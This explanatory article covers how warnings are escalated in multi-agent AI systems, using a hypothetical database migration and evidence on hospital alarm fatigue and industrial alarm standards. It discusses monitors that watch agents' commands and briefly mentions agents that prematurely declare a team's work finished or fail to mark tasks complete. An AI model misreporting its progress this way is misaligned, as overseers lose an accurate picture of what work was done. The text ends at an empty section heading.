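# Escalating warnings in multi-agent AI systems: thresholds, priority levels, interrupts and testing

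## How warnings travel in a system of AI agents

In a multi-agent AI system, one agent, the orchestrator, splits a task into parts, assigns them to subagents and combines the results. Many systems also include monitors, which watch the agents but take no part in the work. Any of these components can detect a sign of trouble, such as a missing file or a command that would destroy data. A warning is a message that reports such a sign, and escalation means passing the warning to a component or person with more authority to act on it.

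The system's designers must decide which warnings to escalate, how urgently, and whether those warnings should interrupt work in progress. Hospitals, industrial plants and computer engineers dealt with versions of this problem long before AI agents existed, and much of the useful evidence comes from them.

### The parts of the system

The language model inside an agent takes in text and produces text. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a language model plus software that turns the model's output into actions, such as running a command or querying a database, and feeds the results back to the model as text. The agent uses each result to plan its next action.

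The model can only take into account what fits in its context window, a limited amount of text measured in tokens (short words or pieces of longer ones). The window holds the agent's instructions, the messages it has received, and the commands it has run with their output. When the window fills up, some of this text has to be removed. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a research system whose lead agent began by saving its plan to a separate memory, because the system would cut off text beyond 200,000 tokens and the plan might be lost. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company's description.

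Each subagent has its own context window. *Create custom subagents*, part of Anthropic's manual for its programming agent Claude Code, describes a typical arrangement. A subagent normally starts with a fresh window, without the orchestrator's conversation or the files the orchestrator has read. It works from the orchestrator's task message and returns a summary, while its search results, logs and failed attempts stay in its own window.

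Reid and colleagues call this layout hub-and-spoke, and they point out that the orchestrator's limitations can become a bottleneck for the whole system, since the other agents generally cannot see the full task. A subagent may therefore find a fault but be unable to tell how much it matters, while the orchestrator, which could tell, does not have the fault in its context window.

A monitor may be another language model, a small classifier that labels actions as acceptable or suspicious, or a few lines of ordinary code that check for a forbidden command.

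Systems also vary in size. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* recommends starting with three to five agents for most work, while Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a team of 1,000. Some systems have no hub, and their agents deal with each other as equals. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with a defined input and output, but have trouble when they must treat each other as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy. Hub-and-spoke systems stay close to the tool pattern. Warnings fit that pattern badly because a tool returns only what was requested, and nobody requests a warning.

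### A database migration with four minutes left

In a hypothetical example, a company uses an orchestrator, eight subagents and two monitors to move its customer database to a new server. Subagent 1 loads the new server from a backup of the old database. Subagent 2 retires the old server and finally deletes the old database. Subagent 3 switches the company's applications over, subagent 4 moves the user accounts and passwords, and subagent 5 checks the backup. Subagent 6 converts addresses to a new format, subagent 7 tests speed, and subagent 8 writes the documentation. One monitor reads the commands the subagents run, and the other tracks spending.

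At 14:00 subagent 5 finds that the backup is missing 40,000 customer records. The new server's data came from that backup, so those records now exist only in the old database, which subagent 2 will delete at 14:04. Subagent 5's task message doesn't mention the deletion, and subagent 2's doesn't mention the backup check. The point of no return, after which the warning can no longer prevent the harm, is 14:04.

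Five other warnings come up in the same minute:

- Subagent 3 reports that one application relies on an outdated software library.
- Subagent 6 has found twelve postal codes in the wrong format.
- Subagent 7 has timed a search that runs two seconds slower on the new server.
- The spending monitor reports that the job has used 80% of its budget.
- The command monitor flags subagent 4 for unauthorized access to the password table, although moving passwords is subagent 4's job.

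None of these needs an answer by 14:04.

### Seven steps from detection to confirmation

Subagent 5's finding has to get through seven steps, which make up the escalation pipeline, to save the records. Each step can fail in its own way.

1. Detection. Subagent 5 counts the records in the backup and compares the total with the old database. If it had only checked that the backup file exists and opens, there would be nothing to send. Reid and colleagues give an invented example of a fault that no agent detects: a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as 105K, and a purchasing agent trusts the figure and orders materials for 105,000.

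2. Decision to send. An agent that has found a fault can report it at once, try to fix it, or carry on. Suppose subagent 5 starts a new backup on its own initiative and mentions the gap in its closing summary at 14:20. It has reported the problem accurately and sixteen minutes too late.

3. Priority. Somebody has to rank the warning against the others. Subagent 5 might well mark it "medium", which is a fair label for an incomplete backup when nobody is about to delete the original. The opposite failure is priority inflation: all six senders mark their warnings urgent, and the mark stops separating them.

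4. Delivery. The message has to reach the orchestrator, and a report that it went out is weak evidence that it did. In Claude Code's agent teams, as Anthropic explains, "sent" means that the software has written the message to the recipient's mailbox file. In one operating mode a classifier reviews every message between agents before delivery, and a message that it blocks never arrives. A warning can also arrive intact and sit there while the orchestrator finishes something else.

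5. Interpretation. The orchestrator has to connect "backup incomplete" with "subagent 2 deletes the old database at 14:04". It might instead read the message as a routine result and schedule another backup for the evening. Reid and colleagues list misinterpretation and loss of information between agents among the main ways these systems fail. Software can add to the confusion: until a 2026 update to Claude Code, a subagent that a server error had cut short could return the error text as if it were the subagent's findings.

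6. Action. The orchestrator has to stop the deletion, either by instructing subagent 2 or by withdrawing its access to the database. The instruction can come too late even when it comes before the deadline. Agents in a Claude Code team finish their current request or command before they shut down, so a shutdown request does nothing about a deletion that has already begun.

7. Confirmation. Some component checks that subagent 2 has really stopped and, later, that a complete backup exists. The typical failure is to close the warning because the stop instruction went out. Status records are not a safe substitute for looking. Anthropic's list of known limitations includes agents that fail to mark finished tasks as complete, and the company also notes that the lead agent sometimes decides the team is done while tasks remain open.

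All the steps up to the action must fit within the same four minutes. If subagent 5 takes 30 seconds to write its message, and the orchestrator needs two minutes to finish a running command and another 40 seconds to read the message and decide, 50 seconds remain to stop subagent 2. The whole path can also be unreliable even when no single step is. If each of the seven steps works 95% of the time and failures are independent, the whole path works about 70% of the time (0.95 to the seventh power).

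A second detector gives the system another chance to notice a problem at the start of the path, but it may help less than it seems. Reid and colleagues warn that agents running on similar models tend to share weaknesses, so a monitor may miss the same problem the subagent missed.

### Polling and interrupts

Getting a message to a busy receiver is an old problem in computer design. *I/O Devices*, a chapter of an operating-systems textbook (Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2019), explains the two basic methods using the example of a disk. A processor that has asked a disk for data can poll it, reading its status repeatedly until it changes from busy to ready. Polling is easy to build but wastes the processor's time whenever the disk is slow. With an interrupt, the processor turns to other work and the disk signals it when the data is ready. The processor then finishes its current instruction,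 saves its place, runs a short routine called the interrupt handler, and returns to what it was doing.

Polling is sometimes better than using interrupts. If a device is fast, it is usually ready at the first poll, and switching to another task and back takes longer than waiting would. If the device's speed varies, the processor can poll briefly and then fall back on interrupts. Interrupts can also overload a machine. When a web server gets a burst of traffic and every incoming packet raises an interrupt, the processor may spend all its time handling interrupts and never serve a page, a condition called livelock. Occasional polling gives the system more control over its schedule. Another remedy is coalescing, in which the device waits briefly and delivers several interrupts as one, though this adds some delay.

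Software can also mask an interrupt, which makes the processor delay or ignore the signal during work that must not be disturbed. Many processors rank interrupts by priority, so the processor can pause its handling of one interrupt to deal with a more urgent one. This is called preemption.

A few signals bypass the mask. Red Hat's *Non-Maskable Interrupts* describes them as generally used only for critical hardware errors, and as a sign that the system is probably about to crash. They normally travel on a separate line. Some machines also use them to detect when the system is too badly stuck to report a fault itself. A device sends a steady stream of non-maskable interrupts, and at each one the handler checks whether an expected ordinary interrupt has failed to arrive.

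Agent systems use both methods. An orchestrator that asks its subagents for their status is polling, whereas messages in a Claude Code team arrive without the lead having to ask. In the database case, an orchestrator that polls every five minutes could easily learn of the backup after 14:04. Polling all eight subagents every 30 seconds would be quick enough but would produce 64 status reports over the four minutes, nearly all of them showing no problem.

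Those reports burden a language model more than they would a processor. A processor restores its saved state once the handler has run, but a model keeps whatever it has read in its context window through every later step. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) describes a programming session with four subagents in which two status checks each pulled a subagent's full transcript, tens of thousands of tokens, into the orchestrator's context, where it stayed after the checks ended. This evidence comes from a single session, and Garg had no token counts for individual steps and could not establish whether the transcripts were the largest overhead. Still, the mechanism follows from how context windows work, and it would apply equally to a long warning that interrupts a model.

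### Missed problems and false alarms

A detector can miss real problems or raise false alarms, so judging it takes two numbers. Suppose the command monitor reviews 1,000 commands during the migration, and 20 of them are harmful.

| | Command is harmful | Command is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor warns | 18 correct warnings | 72 false alarms |
| Monitor stays silent | 2 missed problems | 908 correct silences |

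Recall is the share of real problems that produce a warning. The monitor in the table warned about 18 of 20 real problems, so its recall is 90%. Precision is the share of warnings that correspond to real problems. Of the monitor's 90 warnings, 18 were correct, so its precision is 20%. A false alarm is a warning raised when the condition it reports is absent, like the flag on subagent 4 for unauthorized access. The monitor raises no warning on 93% of harmless commands, but four out of five of its warnings are false because harmless commands are so much more common than real problems.

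Precision and recall don't measure whether a warning was worth sending. Subagent 3's report of an outdated library is correct, but nobody can do anything about the library in the middle of the migration. A warning is actionable if it calls for a response its receiver can make, and a detector with perfect precision can still produce many warnings that are not actionable. The detector's recall also doesn't measure what happens to a warning after it is sent. If half of the monitor's correct warnings get lost before anyone acts on them, the pipeline catches 9 of the 20 harmful commands.

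### Too few warnings or too many

Most detectors send a warning when their level of suspicion passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold generally catches more real problems but raises more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. With a low threshold, the command monitor might catch all 20 harmful commands but raise 280 false alarms, so that one warning in fifteen is real. With a higher one, it might raise only 5 false alarms but catch only 10 of the harmful commands. The same tradeoff exists throughout the pipeline, since a problem can be missed either because too little was sent or because the warning was lost among too many other messages.

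Staff who hear many alarms that need no action come to respond more slowly or weakly, which hospitals call alarm fatigue. The evidence for AI agents comes from developers' own accounts and is thinner than the evidence for people, but it points the same way. Anthropic reports, in a passage quoted by Willison, that early versions of its research system had agents "distracting each other with excessive updates". According to the Claude Code manual, many subagents returning detailed results can use up a significant part of the main context. Garg argues that clutter makes it harder for a model to pick out what matters even when the context window has plenty of room left. If he is right, larger windows would not solve the problem, but he presents this as a working belief and has not measured it.

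In the database case, both policies can lose the records. If the orchestrator accepts only warnings marked "critical", it never receives subagent 5's "medium" warning. If it accepts everything, handles messages in order of arrival and spends 45 seconds on each, it won't reach a backup warning that arrives last of the six until 14:03:45, with 15 seconds left. A stricter filter would help only if it let this warning through, but subagent 5 chooses the label, and its context window contains nothing about the deletion.

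## What frequent alarms do to people: evidence from hospitals and experiments

Manufacturers deliberately set hospital monitors to alarm readily, according to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023). Missing a cardiac arrest is far worse than sending a nurse on an unnecessary trip to the bedside, so a low threshold seems safer. A bedside monitor tracks a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen. It raises an alarm when a reading crosses a preset limit, when its software detects an abnormal heart rhythm, or when a sensor comes loose. Researchers have counted these alarms, checked them by hand, and filmed how nurses respond to them.

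### One month of alarms

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients in that time. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. A nurse with two beds would hear one about every four minutes.

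Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 of the alarms by hand, covering six heart-rhythm problems that the hospital considered serious enough for an audible alarm. They checked all seven available electrical traces of the heart and, when needed, blood pressure and oxygen readings. They found that 88.8% of the alarms were false. Movement is a common cause, and a patient brushing their teeth can produce a trace that looks like a lethal rhythm. The false share ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, to 97% for one kind of abnormally slow rhythm.

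A few patients accounted for much of the total. One patient produced 5,725 of the 12,671 alarms, because the electrical signal was weak in most of the traces and the software failed to count some heartbeats. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, just under 80% of the other patients' alarms were too, so the main result holds. Another patient had a persistent irregular rhythm and an average heart rate of 130 to 135, with the alarm limit set at 130. That patient's monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour over a six-day stay. Drew and colleagues note that the nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and turned the repeated rhythm alarm into a silent message.

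### Why published false-alarm rates disagree

Drew's figure of 88.8% is high but not unusual. Yet *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* (Lu, Kuo and colleagues, 2024) cites one study in which only 15.3% of alarms were false and another in which 43.6% were. Hospitals and equipment differ, but much of the disagreement arises because some researchers count only false alarms, while others count every non-actionable alarm, including the many that are accurate.

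In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) assessed whether alarms in a children's hospital were valid (correctly described the patient's state) and, separately, whether the same alarms were actionable. They avoid the word "false" because other researchers use it inconsistently. Drew's data allow a similar comparison for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the lower chambers of the heart. Treatment guidelines call for drugs only when it lasts 30 seconds or more.

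| Alarms | False | Needed no action |
|---|---|---|
| Children's intensive care (Bonafide and colleagues) | 24% | 87% |
| Children's general ward (Bonafide and colleagues) | 61% | 99% |
| Ventricular tachycardia, adult intensive care (Drew and colleagues) | 87% | 99.7% |

A researcher could therefore truthfully report that either a quarter or seven-eighths of alarms in children's intensive care were useless. The problems behind the two figures also need different fixes. Better sensors and software reduce false alarms, but they don't prevent an accurate alarm for a dip in oxygen that corrects itself in five seconds.

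Some studies use a third category. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* (Fernandes, Miles and Lucena, 2020) describes a week of alarms in a children's intensive care unit, where staff classed 68% as false, 26% as caused by their own handling of the patient, and 5% as significant enough to change treatment. Researchers could count the alarms caused by handling as either false or real.

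The definition of "actionable" can also hide failures. If an alarm counts as actionable only when somebody acted on it, an emergency that everyone ignored counts as an alarm that needed no action. Bonafide and colleagues avoid this by also counting alarms as actionable if they should have led to a response but staff missed or misread them.

*Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine et al., 2016) covers 24 observational studies, in which the share of alarms that were actionable ranged from under 1% to 36%. The studies measured this share in such different ways that the reviewers did not calculate an average.

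### Whether exposure slows the response

Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children over 210 hours, with up to six cameras in a room. They timed how long a nurse took to enter the room, or look in through a window or door, after an alarm that could signal a threat to life. They used only alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. Then they grouped these by how many non-actionable alarms the same patient had produced in the previous two hours. A statistical model of the results gave these response times:

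| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

With 80 or more recent alarms, the raw times on the ward show that nurses reached half of the new ones within 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than in the group with the fewest alarms. But they took 57.6 minutes to reach three-quarters of them, against 17.8 minutes in the group with the fewest. Nurses still answered many alarms at the usual speed, but left others for about an hour.

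These results don't establish that the earlier alarms caused the delay, because the sample was too small to adjust for how sick each child was or how busy each nurse was. The measure also has a problem. A monitor that has sounded 80 times for nothing will probably sound for nothing the next time, so a nurse who puts off that visit may be judging the odds correctly.

The same research group then filmed 100 children and 38 nurses for 551 hours, and used models that accounted for several influences at once. This time the number of recent non-actionable alarms did not predict response time, according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017). Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that nurses came faster if they had only one patient, had less than a year's experience, or had previously responded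 to an alarm from the same child. They came more slowly with each hour of the shift. The average response took seven minutes, but for actionable alarms it took less than one.

Paine and colleagues describe another test, on an adult surgical ward. Nurses took 57.6 seconds to respond to patients in the top quarter for number of alarms and 45.4 seconds for those in the bottom quarter. The number of false alarms made no difference to their response time.

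The best-known finding in this field comes from a small study, and a larger follow-up did not reproduce it. Alarm fatigue may well be real, and most hospital staff would say it is, but nobody has established how much a given number of alarms slows people's responses.

### Deaths linked to alarms

In 2010 a patient at a prominent American hospital had a cardiac arrest after several low-heart-rate alarms, and none of the staff on the unit recalled hearing them. Federal investigators, quoted by Drew and colleagues, concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, named alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor in serious alarm-related incidents. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* (Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues, 2018) cites a US Food and Drug Administration count of 566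 alarm-related deaths.

That number is hard to interpret. "Alarm-related" covers more than fatigue, since it can include deaths after somebody switched an alarm off. Incident databases depend on staff to recognize the link to an alarm and report it, which suggests an undercount. The total also means little without the number of patients monitored or the number saved by alarms.

A death that follows an alarm is also weak evidence that staff mishandled the alarm. In Drew's month of data, six patients had ventricular tachycardia that lasted long enough to need treatment. Five died, and three of those five had asked not to be resuscitated. Paine and colleagues observe that the case for making alarms a national priority rested largely on anecdotes, incident databases and small studies.

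### Desensitization, overload and sensible neglect

In *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) reviewed 32 publications and found no agreed definition of alarm fatigue. Their working definition includes both sensory overload and gradual desensitization. Hiring a second nurse would mainly help with overload, where a nurse takes alarms seriously but can't get to them all. A desensitized nurse has learned that alarms rarely matter and would respond slowly even with nothing else to do.

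Several of the findings above fit overload better than desensitization. Nurses with a single patient responded faster, and on the surgical ward the total number of alarms mattered while the number of false ones did not. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025), a survey of 70 nurses in a German hospital, found that those who worked more than eight days a month scored no higher for alarm fatigue than those who worked fewer, which does not support the idea that alarm fatigue simply builds up with exposure. However, desensitization would predict the fast responses of first-year nurses, although new nurses may just be less able to tell which alarms can wait. The slowdown over a shift could come from either cause, or from ordinary tiredness.

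Shanmugham and colleagues tested the effect of workload in a simulated ward. Thirty nurses and nursing assistants each looked after three mannequins and did routine jobs such as phoning the pharmacy. Half faced 18 alarms at the monitor's default settings. The others faced 11, because the researchers had adjusted the monitor to the patient's condition. The first group dealt with 69% of their alarms and the second with 87%, and people who reported a higher workload tended to deal with fewer.

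Those percentages don't show whether the adjustment made anyone safer, because the published averages don't separate alarms that needed action from alarms that didn't. The adjustment removed seven alarms that needed no action and kept all eight that did. The default group dealt with about 12 alarms on average and the other group with 9 or 10, so the default group could have handled all eight important alarms and skipped only trivial ones. Of the alarms they addressed, though, the default group handled 9.5% incorrectly, compared with 2.6% for the other group.

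Nurses may also neglect alarms for good reason. In *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017) watched ten premature babies in a Dutch hospital for a total of 99 days. The monitors and ventilators raised nearly 6,000 highest-category alarms. When an alarm sounded with no nurse in the room, one came within 90 seconds only 26% of the time.

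That is less worrying than it sounds, because the most common type of alarm, for low blood oxygen, typically lasted ten seconds, and the problem was often over before anyone could have walked to the room. Nurses first checked their handheld devices and the traces on other screens, then decided whether to go. They were more likely to respond to a slow heart rate than to low oxygen, and to a long alarm than to a short one. They responded more readily to unstable babies, such as those with severe infections, than to babies with chronic lung disease, whose oxygen alarms rarely needed action. Joshi and colleagues did not test whether earlier alarms affected these responses.

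People can sort alarms this way only if they have information to sort by. In the 2015 study by Bonafide and colleagues, the text message sent to a nurse's phone contained the room number and the word "monitor" but not the reason for the alarm, so a nurse in the corridor couldn't tell a loose wire from a cardiac arrest.

### Crying wolf

Laboratory experiments can change an alarm's reliability while keeping everything else the same. Bonafide and colleagues cite two from 1995, one led by Getty and one by Bliss, as evidence that when many alarms are false, people quickly learn to ignore them or respond more slowly. Bliss and his colleagues studied probability matching, in which how often people respond roughly matches the share of alarms they believe are real. Fernandes and colleagues report the same pattern from the nursing literature, where nurses who believe that 10% of alarms are real respond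 to about 10% of them.

If people pick which alarms to answer at random, matching makes them miss many real problems. Suppose a monitor raises 100 alarms, ten of them real, and misses no real problems. A nurse who answers ten alarms at random will on average find one of the ten real problems. Recall therefore falls from 100% for the monitor alone to 10% for the monitor and nurse together.

Matching is also the wrong policy whenever nurses cannot tell real alarms from false ones. Suppose checking an alarm takes one minute, and the hospital is willing to spend up to 30 minutes of nursing time to catch one real problem. If one alarm in ten is real, each check is worth three minutes, so the nurse should answer every alarm. If one in a hundred is real, each check is worth only 18 seconds, so the nurse should answer none. Answering a tenth of the alarms is never the best policy, however reliable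 they are. In practice nurses tell real alarms from false ones much better than chance, as the quick responses to actionable alarms in Philadelphia show. But actionable alarms are so rare on a general ward that this result must rest on a small number of cases.

False alarms and misses should also affect people differently. A person who has heard many false alarms has reason to hesitate at the next alarm, while one who has seen several misses has reason to distrust silence and keep checking the patient, which takes time from other work. Silence on a hospital monitor can also be misleading. Drew and colleagues explain that if a heart signal stays noisy for long enough, the monitor stops checking for dangerous rhythms. It raises a technical alarm when this happens, but a nurse who has stopped listening to technical alarms may not realize that the checking has stopped.

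Few recent experiments have tested how frequent alarms affect people. Only two of the 32 publications that Michels and colleagues reviewed used a laboratory design, and both recruited people from outside the clinic, such as university students. In one, participants answered real alarms and ignored false ones while doing a memory task on another screen. Such studies allow good control, but missing an alarm in them does not harm anyone, as it could in a hospital.

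### Fewer alarms, and what happened to patients

Hospitals can prevent some alarms at the sensor. Paine and colleagues describe a hospital where staff replaced the electrodes on patients' skin every day and recorded 46% fewer alarms per bed, although the researchers did no statistical test. In a randomized trial, disposable wires produced 29% fewer alarms for lost signals than reusable ones. These measures remove false alarms without making the monitor less sensitive to real trouble. The two studies of such changes that looked for harm found none.

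Changing the limits is riskier. In a 1997 trial, researchers randomly assigned patients recovering from anesthesia to an oxygen alarm limit of either 90% or 85%. The lower limit cut alarms by 61%, but 6% of patients in that group had truly low oxygen for more than a minute, compared with 2% in the 90% group, presumably because the earlier alarm prompted staff to act. The trial measured the threshold tradeoff in patients, and it is the clearest evidence in this literature that a change shouldn't be judged by the number of alarms it removes.

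Another option is to delay an alarm and drop it if the problem goes away. This can work because most alarms are short. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) recorded 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less. Fernandes and colleagues cite studies in which delays cut false alarms by between 25% and 67%. The researchers in the 1997 trial calculated from their data that a 15-second delay would have produced a reduction similar to that from the lower limit, but would also have postponed the detection of sudden, severe drops in oxygen.

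How long an alarm can safely be delayed depends on how quickly the harm develops and how long the response takes. Joshi and colleagues cite evidence linking oxygen dips of more than a minute in very premature babies to death and later disability. Their monitors already waited ten seconds before sounding, and when a nurse came, it was typically after another 55 seconds. That total is already more than a minute, which leaves no room for a longer delay.

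Most hospitals that reduced alarms changed several things at once. A children's ward that combined new alarm limits, alarm delays, daily electrode changes and earlier removal of unneeded monitors went from 180 alarms per patient per day to 40, with no missed emergencies. An adult heart unit cut audible alarms by 89% without an increase in adverse events. Both results are before-and-after comparisons at single hospitals. Serious events are so rare that a small ward could go months without one even if it had become more dangerous.

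One program did report better outcomes, with emergency rescues falling from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges and transfers to intensive care falling by about half. But the program also introduced continuous oxygen monitoring for every patient on the ward, which may explain the improvement. Wide alarm limits and delays kept alarms to four per patient per day, which may have made monitoring every patient tolerable.

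Research since then hasn't settled the matter. Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, found that the benefits varied between studies, that combined programs had not proved better than single measures, and that there was little direct evidence on whether improvements last or whether staff still notice when patients deteriorate. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026) found only nine eligible studies from 2021 to 2025. Training alone seems to have modest effects. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (2021), nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before they received a manual and to 46.9% afterwards.

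The equipment makes it hard to tailor alarms to patients. Sowan, Staggers and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, asked 30 intensive care nurses to carry out 40 common tasks on the monitors they used at work. Half of the nurses could not correctly change the lower limit for average blood pressure. In Drew's hospital, staff had turned on the monitor's pacemaker setting for only a third of the patients with pacemakers, although leaving it off causes false alarms. If a plan relies on busy staff to adjust settings for each patient, the defaults will often stay in place.

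### What could affect a software receiver

Alarms harm people in some ways that do not apply to AI agents, which do not get tired toward the end of a shift. Michels and colleagues link alarm fatigue to stress and burnout, and the noise itself wears people down.

Any receiver with limited time can be overloaded. At 45 seconds per warning, the orchestrator in the database example could handle 80 an hour, and any beyond that would have to wait.

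Desensitization requires a receiver that learns from earlier alarms. Ordinary code that stops a job whenever a check fails will treat the thousandth failure like the first. It is less clear whether a language model would become desensitized. Its parameters normally stay fixed while it works, but its context window may contain a record of 20 warnings that turned out not to matter, and it could reasonably treat that record as evidence about the next one. Starting it with a fresh context would remove the record, whereas a nurse's memory of past alarms can't be erased. The nursing studies don't show whether models discount warnings this way, so this would have to be tested on models.

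The nurses' method of sorting alarms could carry over too, if the receiver gets enough information. An orchestrator that receives the message "check failed" is in much the same position as the nurse whose phone displayed a room number and the word "monitor". The message needs to include what failed and for how long, unless the orchestrator can check this directly.

Designers can also require software to investigate every warning of a certain type, no matter how many earlier ones were false. That rules out probability matching, but every investigation takes time, so a detector with low precision can still overload the receiver.

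## Alarm floods and alarm rules in industrial plants

Alarms in refinery and chemical plant control rooms can overload people far faster than those in a hospital ward. On July 24, 1994, lightning disrupted the Texaco oil refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* reports that for several hours afterward, operators received alarms more than once every two or three seconds. Several operators failed to notice that liquid was building up in a vessel meant to separate it from gas. The vessel overfilled, which led to an explosion. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators had 275 alarms to recognize, acknowledge and act on.

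Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), investigated and found too many alarms with poorly chosen priorities, which gave operators little help in deciding what to look at first. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* also lists other causes: a control valve that was shut while the control system showed it as open, screens that gave no overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down.

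Fifteen years earlier, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had faced a similar flood. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and that operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind and jammed at one point. The firm that designed the plant had recognized the danger of too many alarms but never resolved it.

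One misleading indicator light did as much harm as the alarm flood. A relief valve had stuck open and was letting reactor coolant escape, but the light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators therefore believed the valve was closed, and the leak continued for over two hours.

### The standards and their numbers

After Milford Haven, HSE had other plants surveyed, and the refinery's problems were widespread, according to Human Factors 101. The survey became the basis for EEMUA 191, a guide first published in 1999 by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association. Two formal standards built on the guide, ISA-18.2 (2009) from the International Society of Automation and IEC 62682 (2014) from the International Electrotechnical Commission. *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms* (Atkinson, 2015) describes these documents as effectively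 mandatory in high-hazard industries, because regulators treat them as good practice.

Their most important rule is the definition of an alarm. ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022) uses the standard's wording, in which an alarm alerts the operator to a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". A message that a pump has started on schedule is therefore not an alarm, and neither is a fault that can wait for next week's maintenance crew. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* adds that every alarm should have a defined response, and that operators should have enough time to carry it out. Plant engineers are supposed to decide whether an alarm is actionable before they install it, whereas hospital researchers mostly judged this after the alarm had sounded.

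The standards also set numerical targets. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from a British-based engineering institution, collects them:

| Measure, per operator console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
| Share of time in flood | under 1% | over 2.5% |
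| Stale alarms (active for about a day or more) | under 5 (ISA and IEC) or under 10 (EEMUA) | more than 20 |

The target for the average is based on an estimate that an operator needs ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the process recover. A flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the count drops below five. Because the threshold for ending a flood is lower than the one for starting it, a rate that hovers around ten is treated as one long flood instead of many short ones.

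The standards count floods and peaks separately because a monthly average can hide them. Suppose a console gets one alarm every ten minutes for 30 days, or 4,320 in all. Adding the alarms from the last 11 minutes at Milford Haven would raise the average only from 1 to 1.06 per ten minutes.

The recommended spread of alarm priorities is about 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high. Kim VanCamp explains in *Alarm Management By the Numbers* that engineers usually assign a priority by combining the severity of the consequences with the time available to act. VanCamp sits on the ISA-18.2 committee and manages alarm products for Emerson, a supplier of control systems. He regards priority as a tie-breaker when several alarms compete, and he warns against setting it by the worst imaginable chain of events. Nearly any fault could end in catastrophe if the operator, the automatic protection and the emergency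 crew all failed, so engineers who reason that way mark most alarms critical.

### Justifying each alarm

A plant that follows the standards begins by writing an alarm philosophy, a document that defines what counts as an alarm, how to set priorities, who is responsible for what, and which targets the site will use. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that without one, different engineers assign priorities inconsistently, and that a cause and its effects can all raise alarms of similar priority.

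Next, the staff gather candidate alarms. For a new plant, these come from design reviews and hazard studies. An existing plant has a database of alarms, often with no record of why anyone added them.

Then comes rationalization, in which a team that includes operators reviews the candidates against the philosophy. For each alarm they keep, they record why it exists and what the operator should do. An entry for an imaginary storage tank might look like this:

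| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cause | Inlet valve stuck open |
| Consequence | Tank overflows at 10 meters |
| Response | Stop the feed pump, then send someone to check the valve |
| Time available | 15 minutes |
| Alarm limit | 8.5 meters |
| Priority | High |

An alarm limit must leave operators enough time to respond. If the level in a tank can rise by 10 centimeters a minute, an alarm at 8.5 meters leaves 15 minutes before the tank overflows. If the response takes 20 minutes, the team has to lower the limit or protect the tank another way, such as with an automatic shutoff. The team should remove any alarm for which nobody can specify a response.

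The review also reveals duplicate alarms. In VanCamp's example, a pump that stops unexpectedly sets off separate alarms for pump failure, low flow and low pressure, although the operator has only one problem to solve.

Reviewing thousands of alarms takes a lot of work, so the IChemE Safety Centre says existing plants can start with the "bad actors", the alarms that repeat often and unnecessarily. If the priorities are far out of line, it recommends a full review, because changing them one at a time can make matters worse. Before changing anything, a team can apply its proposed rules to the past month's alarm log to see how many alarms would have remained.

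Once the alarms are in use, staff track alarm metrics continuously and periodically compare them with the targets. An audit also examines working practices, such as whether people get approval before changing an alarm. ISA notes that a good system can deteriorate as sensors age and the process changes, so this work is ongoing.

### Deadbands, delays, shelving and suppression

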